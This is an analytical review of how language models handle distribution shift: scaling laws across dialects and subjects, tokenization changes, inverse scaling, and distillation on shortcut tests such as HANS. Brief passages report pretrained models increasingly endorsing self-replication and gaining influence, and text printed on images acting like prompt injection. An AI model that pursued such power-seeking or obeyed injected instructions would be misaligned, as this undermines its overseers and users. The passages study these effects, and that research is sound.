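Hendrycks and colleagues could easily tell which data were OOD for a fine-tuned BERT because they knew exactly which reviews they had fine-tuned it on. Most makers of large language models do not publish their training text, which covers much of the public web. Outsiders often can't tell whether a passage resembles the training text or was part of it.

Researchers therefore have to choose a specific kind of shift. Some compare groups of texts that are probably not equally common in the training data, such as two dialects or two academic subjects. Others keep the content of a question but change its form, or write questions where a habit learned in training leads to the wrong answer. Questions written after a model's training ended are useful too, because the model can't have memorized them. But new questions may simply be harder than old ones, as the Daily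 Mail questions were harder than the CNN ones. Testing several models on both sets only partly solves this, since harder questions can lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores.

Many of these studies measure loss instead of accuracy. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average negative log probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes gives bits per byte, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Loss changes smoothly as models grow, whereas accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable one.

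### Subject gaps closed, but some dialect gaps widened

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how the difference in model performance between two groups of texts changes with training computation. They trained 255 models from scratch, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. CommonPile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, DCLM Baseline contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings. For each compute budget, they tried different combinations of model size and amount of text and used the best.

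An ordinary scaling law describes how the loss E falls as compute F grows:

E(F) = α · F^(−β)

Here α sets the starting level and β the rate of improvement. Dividing one group's law by that of a reference group gives the relative scaling law:

E_group(F) / E_reference(F) = γ · F^(Δβ)

where γ = α_group / α_reference and Δβ = β_reference − β_group. If Δβ is negative, the group is catching up with the reference group. If it is positive, the group is falling behind, even though its own loss may be falling too.

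For academic subjects, Held and colleagues used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with science and mathematics (STEM) as the reference group. In the models trained on Nemotron-CC, the hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss on STEM from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on the humanities from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05. With CommonPile, the loss was initially 29% higher on the humanities than on STEM and 16% higher on the social sciences, but both gaps shrank to within 5%. With DCLM, the humanities gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%, perhaps because filtered web pages contain little good legal and philosophical writing.

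The results for dialects were less uniform. The International Corpus of English contains about a million words from each of several countries, all collected in the same way. The researchers used only the written texts, with US English as the reference. Loss fell for every variety, but at different rates.

| Variety of English | Change relative to US English per tenfold increase in compute |
| --- | --- |
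| Canada | Gains 0.3–0.5% |
| Singapore | Gains 0–0.1% |
| Nigeria | Falls behind by 0.3–0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | Falls behind by 0.5–0.9% |

These effects are small. At the rates in the table, a hundredfold increase in compute changes the ratio by less than 2%. But varieties with more English-speaking internet users when the corpus was collected improved faster (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties). The number of users had no clear relation to how far behind a variety started. This fits the idea that a group's share of the training text affects how fast a model improves on it, although ten varieties is a small sample and Held and colleagues estimated the number of speakers, not the amount of text in each dataset.

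They also tried to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. When they enlarged the model but kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between dialects widened in much the same way. When they gave a 40-million-parameter model more text, performance improved on all the dialects and the gaps stayed the same. So model size seems to be responsible for the widening. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because 40 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the paper gives two very different figures for the fixed amount of text (10 billion tokens and about 500 million).

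A third comparison used statements about AI behavior that Anthropic had collected for safety testing. As compute grew, models assigned higher probabilities to answers endorsing self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence, but the probabilities of answers endorsing scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. These models were only pretrained, so the result is weak evidence about how a finished assistant behaves.

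### A ratio can widen while the difference shrinks

Accuracy gaps are usually measured as differences, whereas a relative scaling law uses a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, the reference group's loss is 1.00 bits per byte at 10¹⁸ operations and falls with β = 0.1, while another group's loss is 1.20 at the same point and falls with β = 0.095.

| Compute | Reference group | Other group | Difference | Ratio |
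| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 1.23 |

Both groups get better models, and the difference in loss between them shrinks by more than a quarter, but the ratio widens. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because, when losses are already low, a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what a model can do. That choice is reasonable, but "the gap widens with scale" can refer to either the difference or the ratio.

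Another weakness of the ratio is that it can rise even when a larger model improves equally on both groups. Any text has a floor below which no model's loss can fall, and the floor is higher for text that is inherently harder to predict, for example because it contains more unusual names. Suppose the floor is 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for another, and a small model's loss is 0.6 above the floor for both, giving losses of 1.0 and 1.2. If a larger model halves the part above the floor, the losses become 0.7 and 0.9, and the ratio rises from 1.20 to 1.29. The relative scaling law has no term for such a floor, so some of the apparent divergence between dialects could come from differences in how predictable the texts are. The correlation with the number of internet users suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

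### Pretraining data matter more than size

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked the question that Miller, Taori and their colleagues had asked about image classifiers: if a model's performance on one dataset is known, what else affects its performance on another? They plotted loss on one dataset, x, against loss on a second, y, and fitted a curve that does include floors:

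L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on the given pretraining data could reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the curve. If small and large models fall on the same curve, size affects L_y only by changing L_x. This is equivalent to moving along the line in the image experiments.

The researchers used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They trained their own models with 59 million to 420 million parameters and added public ones with up to 20 billion. Some models were transformers, such as Llama and GPT models, and others used Mamba, a design without the attention mechanism of transformers. The researchers changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the curves from before and after each change.

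| What changed | Area between the curves |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model reads at once | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Two of their Llama models illustrate this. Both have 417 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on C4, a general collection of web pages, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational value.

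| Loss (lower is better) | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average on five collections of general text | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average on five question sets | 4.78 | 4.04 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5.33 | 2.24 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 3.76 | 3.96 |

The two models are equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages is much better on the question sets. Most of that advantage comes from MMLU. The same model is slightly worse on PIQA, so it isn't more robust in general; its training data are closer to some of the tests.

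This result agrees with the finding that CLIP's robustness came from its data, but the controlled comparisons of size stop at 420 million parameters. Another limit is that the study measures loss on the correct answer, which can follow a smooth curve even when a model has learned nothing useful for the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the Mamba models fitted the curve well but never beat random guessing.

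The two 2025 studies seem to disagree about whether size matters, but they can mostly be reconciled because the ratio of two losses can change as models move along a single curve. Also, an effect that is negligible next to a change of training data could still be enough to put some dialects further behind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured areas over an interval 2 bits per byte wide, so an area of 0.02 is an average distance of 0.01 bits per byte. For a loss near 1 bit per byte, that is about 1%, which is as large as the changes in the dialect study.

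### Larger models lost a smaller share when tokens were unusual

Averages over many tests can hide differences between tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, average loss falls smoothly, while performance on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. Two other 2026 studies tested larger and smaller versions of the same models on specific changes to their inputs and reached opposite conclusions about the effect of size.

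*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tests models on text that is unchanged but split into tokens differently. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way. It might treat "time" as one token, although "ti" and "me" are also in its vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi instead picked random alternative splits, which models almost never see in training. Models can also encounter unfamiliar splits in real use, for example when developers replace a model's tokenizer after pretraining to support a new language.

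The study covered 27 languages and compared three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. MLQA contains questions about passages, and MGSM contains grade-school math problems. The drops in points below are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Qwen3 model | MLQA score with normal tokens | Drop with unusual tokens | MGSM score with normal tokens | Drop with unusual tokens |
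| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 47.6 | 14.65% (7.0 points) | 44.3 | 21.09% (9.3 points) |
| 8 billion | 58.1 | 12.00% (7.0 points) | 45.9 | 19.95% (9.2 points) |
| 14 billion | 65.3 | 10.84% (7.1 points) | 45.3 | 16.21% (7.3 points) |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness increases with size, but on MLQA that depends on the measure. All three models lose about 7 points. The relative drop shrinks with size, from 14.65% to 10.84%, only because the larger models start from higher scores. The larger models are still clearly the better choice, since the biggest scores about 58 with unusual tokens, which is more than the smallest scores with normal ones.

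MGSM is better evidence that size itself helps. The three models score nearly the same with normal tokens, but the largest loses about two points less than the others. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also score similarly with normal tokens, and the larger one loses slightly less (7.5% against 9.0% on one set, 7.2% against 8.5% on the other). The smallest model's multiple-choice scores are unusable because it often failed to follow the instructions.

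Differences between model families are larger than any of these. Across six tasks, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% on average, while Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, lost 11.4%.

### Larger models changed their answers more often when text covered the picture

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found the opposite pattern in models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They rotated, shifted and resized the pictures, or printed a short text on them, such as "Answer is B". The printed letter was always one the model had not chosen for the original picture. The table shows how often the text changed the models' answers on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and SEEDBench, which tests more general visual understanding.

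| Model | Answers changed, MMMU | Answers changed, SEEDBench | SEEDBench accuracy without the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 25.4% | 19.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 48.8% | 27.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 38.5% | 19.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 39.3% | 34.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 20.2% | 20.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 31.8% | 31.6% | 53.0% |

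On MMMU, every larger Qwen3-VL model changed its answers more often than the smallest one. On SEEDBench, the 8-billion-parameter model changed its answers about as often as the smallest. The largest model's result is hard to interpret because its accuracy was oddly low even on the original pictures, apparently due to how the researchers scored answers.

A changed answer can be an improvement, because the printed letter may be right when the model's first answer was wrong. In a test of the smallest Qwen3-VL model on 10,430 SEEDBench pictures with printed text, the text turned 685 right answers into wrong ones and 881 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.5%. A low rate of changes doesn't mean that a model is good either, since a model that answers "A" to every question never changes its answer.

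Larger models may also be better at reading the printed text, or more likely to treat it as an instruction. The meaning of the text clearly mattered, because in the smallest Qwen3-VL model, random letters changed only 6.4% of answers and an empty box 4.3%. Wani and colleagues compare the effect to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. But this can't explain everything, because rotating the picture without adding any text changed 25.9% of the larger Gemma model's answers, compared with 17.3% of the smaller one's.

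The evidence is mixed on whether the two studies differ because size helps when an input is merely unusual but not when it contains a misleading cue. The audit of 194 vision-language models fits that explanation, since size hardly helped against misleading backgrounds and objects, but the results on rotated pictures don't. One test also measures lost accuracy and the other changed answers, so together they don't show that size has opposite effects on accuracy under the two kinds of shift.

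### A theory in which larger models tolerate more shift

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that robustness grows with size for in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

In their setting, each task is to predict a number y from a list of d numbers x. The rule is linear, with some random noise, and differs from task to task. The prompt contains N examples of x and y, followed by a new x. The tasks follow a Gaussian distribution, and an adversary may shift this distribution by up to ρ. (They measure ρ by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the tasks to turn one distribution into the other.) They then prove an upper bound:

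worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + a small term of order 1/N

The capacity m is the dimension of each attention head, or how many numbers the head uses to represent a token. The constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. For a fixed amount of extra error, the shift that the model can be guaranteed to tolerate grows in proportion to √m, so doubling that shift takes heads with four times the dimension.

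The proof assumes a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Real language models have many layers and pass their attention scores through a nonlinear function, the softmax. In the simplified model, training leads to a predictor equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule while keeping its coefficients small. The formula for ridge regression does not contain m. Capacity enters through a further assumption, that a model's sensitivity to changes in the task falls in proportion to √(d/m). The researchers checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that they follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions hold for real models.

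The paper also reports a rough check on 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The check measured each model's tolerance for wrongly labeled examples in the prompt, meaning the largest share of wrong labels at which the model still got at least 70% of its answers right. Head dimensions in these models range only from 64 to 128, so the theory allows tolerance to grow by a factor of only 1.4 from the smallest to the largest. In the Qwen2.5 family, tolerance rose as model size increased from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but it was slightly lower at 7 billion than at 3 billion (0.57 against 0.60 with four examples). Those figures are puzzling, because the paper describes testing shares only up to 0.5.

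Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on prompts without wrong labels. As with the line for image classifiers, a model's ordinary ability accounts for most of its performance under shift. A model can also pass this test by ignoring the examples and using what it already knows, and Zhang and colleagues think this happened in their sentiment task.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

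The strongest evidence against "bigger is better" once came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling. Inverse scaling means that models get worse at a task as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11. The tasks were easy for people, whose answers agreed with the official ones at least 98% of the time.

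In one task, models had to complete a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended differently. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Another task redefined π as 462 and included questions that depended on the new value. A third added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, and models tended to answer as if the word weren't there. In a fourth, models had to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's examples, all the good bets had won and all the bad ones had lost, but the bet to be judged was either a good one that had lost or a bad one that had won.

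These failures resemble shortcuts. In each case, a pattern usually works in the training text or the prompt, and larger models are better at picking it up. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes: memorized text that overrides the instructions, imitation of bad reasoning in the training data, an easier task that distracts from the real one, and correct but misleading examples.

Many of the trends did not continue at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell at first on six tasks, then rose again at the largest size. It rose steadily on one task, and the other four still showed inverse scaling. They suggested, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor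 the distracting one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can identify the intended task.

The recovery was partial, since the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest on several tasks. Putting one solved example in the prompt turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped trends. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped further on many tasks, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. By contrast, on one contest task, which tested whether models obey instructions hidden in their input, performance improved with size and then declined.

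All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the contest doesn't show which tasks current models fail. But it is still evidence that a trend among small models may not continue in larger ones. The trends in the dialect study may not continue either, since its largest models used about 25,000 times less compute than PaLM.

More recently, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) claims to find inverse scaling on 115 benchmark problems, where larger models do worse. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On them, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters score 48–68%, and those with 70 billion or more score 41–54%. But larger models will do worse on some problems in any large benchmark by chance, and a large average effect is unsurprising when the problems were selected for showing it.

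A stronger test would be to work out what the 115 problems have in common, write new ones of the same kind, and see whether larger models do worse on those too. McKenzie and colleagues took a similar precaution with models instead of questions. Contestants developed their tasks on public models, and the organizers then checked the results on private models that the contestants could not use.

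## Distilled language models on tests that penalize shortcuts

DistilBERT trailed its teacher on some of the shifted data in the 2020 study, but that study had no same-size baseline and no test sets that targeted a known shortcut. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) included both in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They found that distilled models do much worse than their teacher when a shortcut fails, and they blame distillation for a significant part of the loss. Their scores, however, suggest that size accounts for most of it, because on their best-known test a small model trained without a teacher loses almost as much as a distilled one.

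### HANS, a test in which shared words mislead

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced the HANS test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for models trained on MNLI. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the second sentence uses only words from the first, it usually follows, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. The researchers counted 2,158 training pairs that support this shortcut and only 261 that go against it.

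HANS contains 30,000 pairs in which all the words of the second sentence come from the first. The second sentence follows in half of them. In the other half it doesn't, as in this pair:

- The doctor was paid by the actor.
- The doctor paid the actor.

Some pairs target narrower versions of the shortcut. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the unbroken string "the actor danced", but the doctor danced, not the actor. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the complete clause "the artist slept", but does not imply that the artist slept.

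HANS has only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", and counts both "contradicts" and "neither" as "does not follow". A model that always answers "follows" scores 50%, the same as random guessing. BERT Base came close to always answering "follows". It was right on nearly all the pairs where the shortcut works and on few of the others, and it got every pair wrong where the subject and object trade places. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the shortcut worked, so their mistakes did not come from the shortcut.

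### Most of the loss on HANS comes with being small

Du and colleagues compared BERT Base, the teacher, with four models of 66 million parameters each. DistilBERT and MiniLM learned from BERT Base during pretraining. The other two had no teacher. One was a "truncated" model made of the first six layers of BERT Base, and the other was a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned all five models in the same way and averaged the results of three runs.

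Besides HANS, the experiments included two other tasks, FEVER and QQP. In FEVER, a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and the wording of the claim alone often gives away the answer. Two "symmetric" test sets remove that advantage. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The PAWS test sets contain pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. For example, a pair might consist of a question about flights from Paris to Rome and one about flights from Rome to Paris.

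| Test | BERT Base | DistilBERT | MiniLM | Truncated | Pretrained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| HANS | 59.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| FEVER | 86.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| FEVER, symmetric 1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| FEVER, symmetric 2 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
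| PAWS, Wikipedia | 48.9 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| PAWS, QQP | 34.7 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 33.9 |

DistilBERT is 1.9 points worse than its teacher on MNLI but 8.6 points worse on HANS. On HANS, the teacher scores 59.8, a model of DistilBERT's size pretrained from scratch scores 52.2, and DistilBERT scores 51.2. So 7.6 of the 8.6 points accompany the smaller size, and one point accompanies distillation. This split varies across the five shifted test sets.

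| Test | DistilBERT minus BERT Base | Part that comes with size | Part that comes with distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | −8.6 | −7.6 | −1.0 |
| FEVER, symmetric 1 | −7.0 | −4.2 | −2.8 |
| FEVER, symmetric 2 | −4.1 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| PAWS, Wikipedia | −0.8 | −2.5 | +1.7 |
| PAWS, QQP | −0.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

FEVER is the best evidence here that distillation does harm, since it accounts for about half of the loss. But DistilBERT is also 1.3 points behind the baseline on familiar FEVER data, so part of its deficit is not caused by distribution shift. The symmetric test sets are also small. With 712 examples, a score near 55% has a standard error of almost two points. The result also depends on the baseline, since DistilBERT is only 0.7 points worse than the truncated model on one symmetric set and ties with it on the other.

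DistilBERT beats the model pretrained from scratch on PAWS, but all five models score below 50%. That is worse than random guessing, so none of them handles scrambled word order well.

### Why the HANS figures are less exact than they look

DistilBERT scores only 1.2 points higher on HANS than a model that always answers "follows", and the model pretrained from scratch scores only 2.2 points higher. This comparison cannot show whether distillation seriously damages a model that has learned to avoid the shortcut, because neither small model had learned to avoid it.

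The teacher's score is uncertain for a different reason. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT Base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on the HANS pairs in which the subject and object are swapped. An average of three runs could easily be several points too high or too low on such pairs.

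Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found that the training program also matters. They fine-tuned BERT models of several sizes, none of which had a teacher, with a widely used program and with their own.

| BERT model | Parameters | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 4 million | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Medium | 42 million | 51.0 | 52.0 |
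| Base | 110 million | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| Large | 340 million | 72.0 | 77.8 |

BERT Base scores 54% with one program and 69% with the other, although its MNLI accuracy is about 84% with both. The small models' scores barely change. If Du and colleagues' BERT Base had scored 54%, the loss from being small would have been about 2 points instead of 7.6, and at 69% it would have been about 17. The medium model's scores varied by well under a point between runs, so DistilBERT's one-point deficit may be real, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty about the teacher's score.

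"Small" could also mean having few parameters or having few layers. ALBERT's base version, with its shared layers, has only 11 million parameters, but it scored 67% and 69% with the two programs. Du and colleagues also made a 65-million-parameter version of BERT Base by pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. It kept all twelve layers and scored 54.7%, more than any of their six-layer models of about the same size. The number of layers may matter more than the number of parameters, but neither study varied one while holding the other fixed.

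### A measure that can penalize accuracy on familiar data

Du and colleagues base their claim about distillation mainly on a score they call relative bias. It divides a compressed model's relative drop by BERT Base's:

relative bias = [(ID − OOD) / ID for the compressed model] ÷ [(ID − OOD) / ID for BERT Base]

A value above 1 means the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT Base does. On HANS, DistilBERT loses (82.3 − 51.2) / 82.3, or 37.8%, of its accuracy and BERT Base loses 29.0%, so the relative bias is 1.30. The paper gives 1.289. Some of its other values also differ slightly from those calculated from the printed accuracies, but not by enough to change the comparison.

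Averaged over the three tasks, the relative bias is 1.162 for MiniLM, 1.159 for DistilBERT, 1.155 for the truncated model and 1.130 for the model pretrained from scratch. Du and colleagues conclude from the distilled models having the highest values that compression itself plays a significant role. But the model pretrained from scratch, which was not compressed, has most of the excess over 1, and the truncated model's value is almost the same as DistilBERT's.

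Relative bias can also rise when a model improves. MiniLM and the truncated model score nearly the same on HANS (51.4 and 51.6), but MiniLM's relative bias there is higher (1.309 versus 1.247), mostly because it is 2.3 points more accurate on MNLI. A company choosing between the two models would have no reason to count that extra accuracy against MiniLM.

Du and colleagues also argue that size alone doesn't determine robustness. They removed 28 of BERT Base's 144 attention heads in three different ways, and the three equally sized models scored 55.5, 53.7 and 55.3 on HANS. But this 1.8-point spread is no larger than one might expect from fine-tuning the same model several times, so it is weak evidence about the effects of compression.

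### Easy and hard examples

Du and colleagues suggest that compressed models do worse when a shortcut fails because they fit the easy examples and neglect the hard ones. To test this, the researchers used an existing division of MNLI's development set, in which an example is easy if a model can get it right from the second sentence alone and hard otherwise.

The evidence comes from pruned models, not distilled ones. A model was 16.1 points more accurate on easy examples than on hard ones with 40% of its weights removed, and 22.7 points more accurate with 85% removed. The wider gap fits the explanation, but almost any change that weakens a model will lower its accuracy more on hard examples than on easy ones. A stronger test would compare pruned models with uncompressed models of the same overall accuracy.

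The only data point for distilled models comes from MiniLM, which scored 90.9% on easy examples and 73.2% on hard ones, a difference of 17.7 points. The paper gives no corresponding figures for BERT Base or the undistilled small models, so it doesn't show whether distillation widened the difference.

### A teacher during fine-tuning helped

DistilBERT and MiniLM were trained with a teacher only during pretraining. Du and colleagues also used a teacher to fine-tune MiniLM. They first trained BERT Base on the task, then trained MiniLM to match its outputs. Comparing MiniLM fine-tuned with and without this teacher isolates the effect of distillation on the task better than comparing DistilBERT with any other small model, because the student is the same model in both cases.

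| How MiniLM was fine-tuned | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| Distillation with adjusted softening | 83.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 63.3 |

Ordinary distillation raised the HANS score by 2.3 points without changing MNLI accuracy. It also helped on both FEVER tests, while results on PAWS were mixed (−0.1 and +0.8). In this experiment, distilling on the task made a small model slightly more robust, although the paper's general conclusion suggests the opposite.

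The last row of the table shows the method that Du and colleagues propose. It softens the teacher's answers most on easy examples, so that the student does not become overconfident about them. They make five pruned copies of BERT Base, removing between 20% and 85% of the weights, and calculate each copy's loss on every training example. If the five losses vary a lot, they treat the example as hard. They convert this variance into a number d, which is 1 for the hardest example and lower for easier ones, and change the teacher's probabilities tⱼ to

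sⱼ = tⱼᵈ / Σₖ tₖᵈ

This is the same as using Hinton and colleagues' temperature, with T = 1/d set separately for each example. Suppose the teacher gives the three MNLI labels probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. For the hardest example, these stay the same. With d = 0.5, the lowest value used for MNLI, they become about 76%, 16% and 8%.

The method gained another 4.1 points on HANS over ordinary distillation. But much of that gain does not depend on the softening. Two existing techniques that give hard or misclassified examples more weight in training brought MiniLM to 55.6% and 55.7%.

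### A larger comparison finds the same split

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, ran a much larger set of experiments. They distilled BERT and T5 language models in five sizes, along with two families of image models. They tried ordinary training and eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. For each student, they also trained a model of the same size without a teacher. The shifted language tests were again HANS and PAWS.

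Averaged over text and images, teachers and students differed by 7.3 points on the shifted data, while distilled and undistilled models of the same size differed by only 0.7. On the language tasks alone, the difference between distilled and undistilled models was generally within a point in either direction. This agrees well with the split on HANS. One caveat is that in Bhargava and colleagues' scores, BERT models of medium size or smaller are all close to 50% on HANS, so they could hardly have differed by much.

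Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that undistilled models are less biased, meaning that they have a smaller gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Distillation widened this gap by raising accuracy on familiar data, with almost no loss of OOD accuracy.

They also found that a larger teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student, and that students do better when they are close in size to their teacher. One remedy is to distill in steps, from the largest model to the next largest and so on down. This cut the average OOD difference between teacher and student from 7.3 to 5.9 points. Better training data cut it to 5.4.

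*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar split outside language. Small network-traffic classifiers generally relied on a planted shortcut about twice as much as a far larger teacher model, whether or not they were distilled from it.

### Paraphrasing the examples and weighting the teacher

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, start from the view that distillation transfers robustness poorly and propose two causes. First, the student picks up shortcuts from the distillation dataset. Second, ordinary distillation weights every example equally, so the student copies the teacher just as closely on examples where the teacher relied on a shortcut.

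They distilled models from two families, DeBERTa-v3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Qwen student has 0.5 billion parameters and its teacher 1.5 billion. Their method has four steps:

1. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each training example in several ways. It changes features such as length, word order and vocabulary but keeps the right answer the same. The researchers discard rewrites that would change the answer.
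2. The teacher answers every version. The average disagreement between pairs of its answers is D.
3. Each example gets a weight w = exp(−D/τ), where τ sets how strongly to penalize disagreement. With τ = 1, an example with D = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.61.
4. The student trains on all the versions. The weight multiplies the part of the loss that makes the student match its teacher, while the part that uses the true labels stays unweighted.

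Kannangara and Dutta also trained students on the rewritten data with equal weights, to separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the weights. The table gives accuracy for HANS and SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, and F1 for two question-answering tests, SQuAD-v2 and Natural Questions. F1 gives partial credit for answers that partly match the correct one. The SQuAD-v2 scores are on familiar data and the rest are on shifted data.

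| Student and test | Ordinary distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa, SNLI | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, SNLI | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, SQuAD-v2 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
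| Qwen, Natural Questions | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Almost all of the DeBERTa student's gain on HANS comes from the paraphrases, which add 8.6 points. The weights add only 0.5, less than the typical variation between runs. The weights matter more for Qwen, adding 2.2 points on HANS and 3.6 on SNLI, though part of the SNLI gain offsets a 1.3-point drop caused by the paraphrases.

The method treats all examples almost equally, which helps explain why the weights do so little for DeBERTa. In a sample of 5,000 MNLI examples, the average weight was 0.87 and none was below 0.5.

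The gain from paraphrases is not very surprising, because some of the rewrites deliberately reduce the word overlap between the two sentences or break shortcuts based on sentence structure, and HANS tests those same shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already shown that BERT does very well on HANS after training on similar examples. The improvement shows that a student can learn to avoid a shortcut its developers know about, but it is weaker evidence that a student can avoid shortcuts they have missed.

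The paraphrases also give the student several times as many examples to train on. That alone might help, since Bhargava and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores. In Kannangara and Dutta's tests, the DeBERTa student with paraphrases and weights scored 52.0% on HANS with 5,000 original examples, 60.8% with 10,000 and 68.2% with 50,000. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary student the same number of training steps.

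### A stable answer can still be wrong

The weighting assumes that a teacher relies on sound features when its answer stays the same across paraphrases, but a teacher can also be consistently wrong. If it answers "follows" whenever two sentences share most of their words, and all the paraphrases keep those words, its answer never changes, so D is zero and the example gets full weight.

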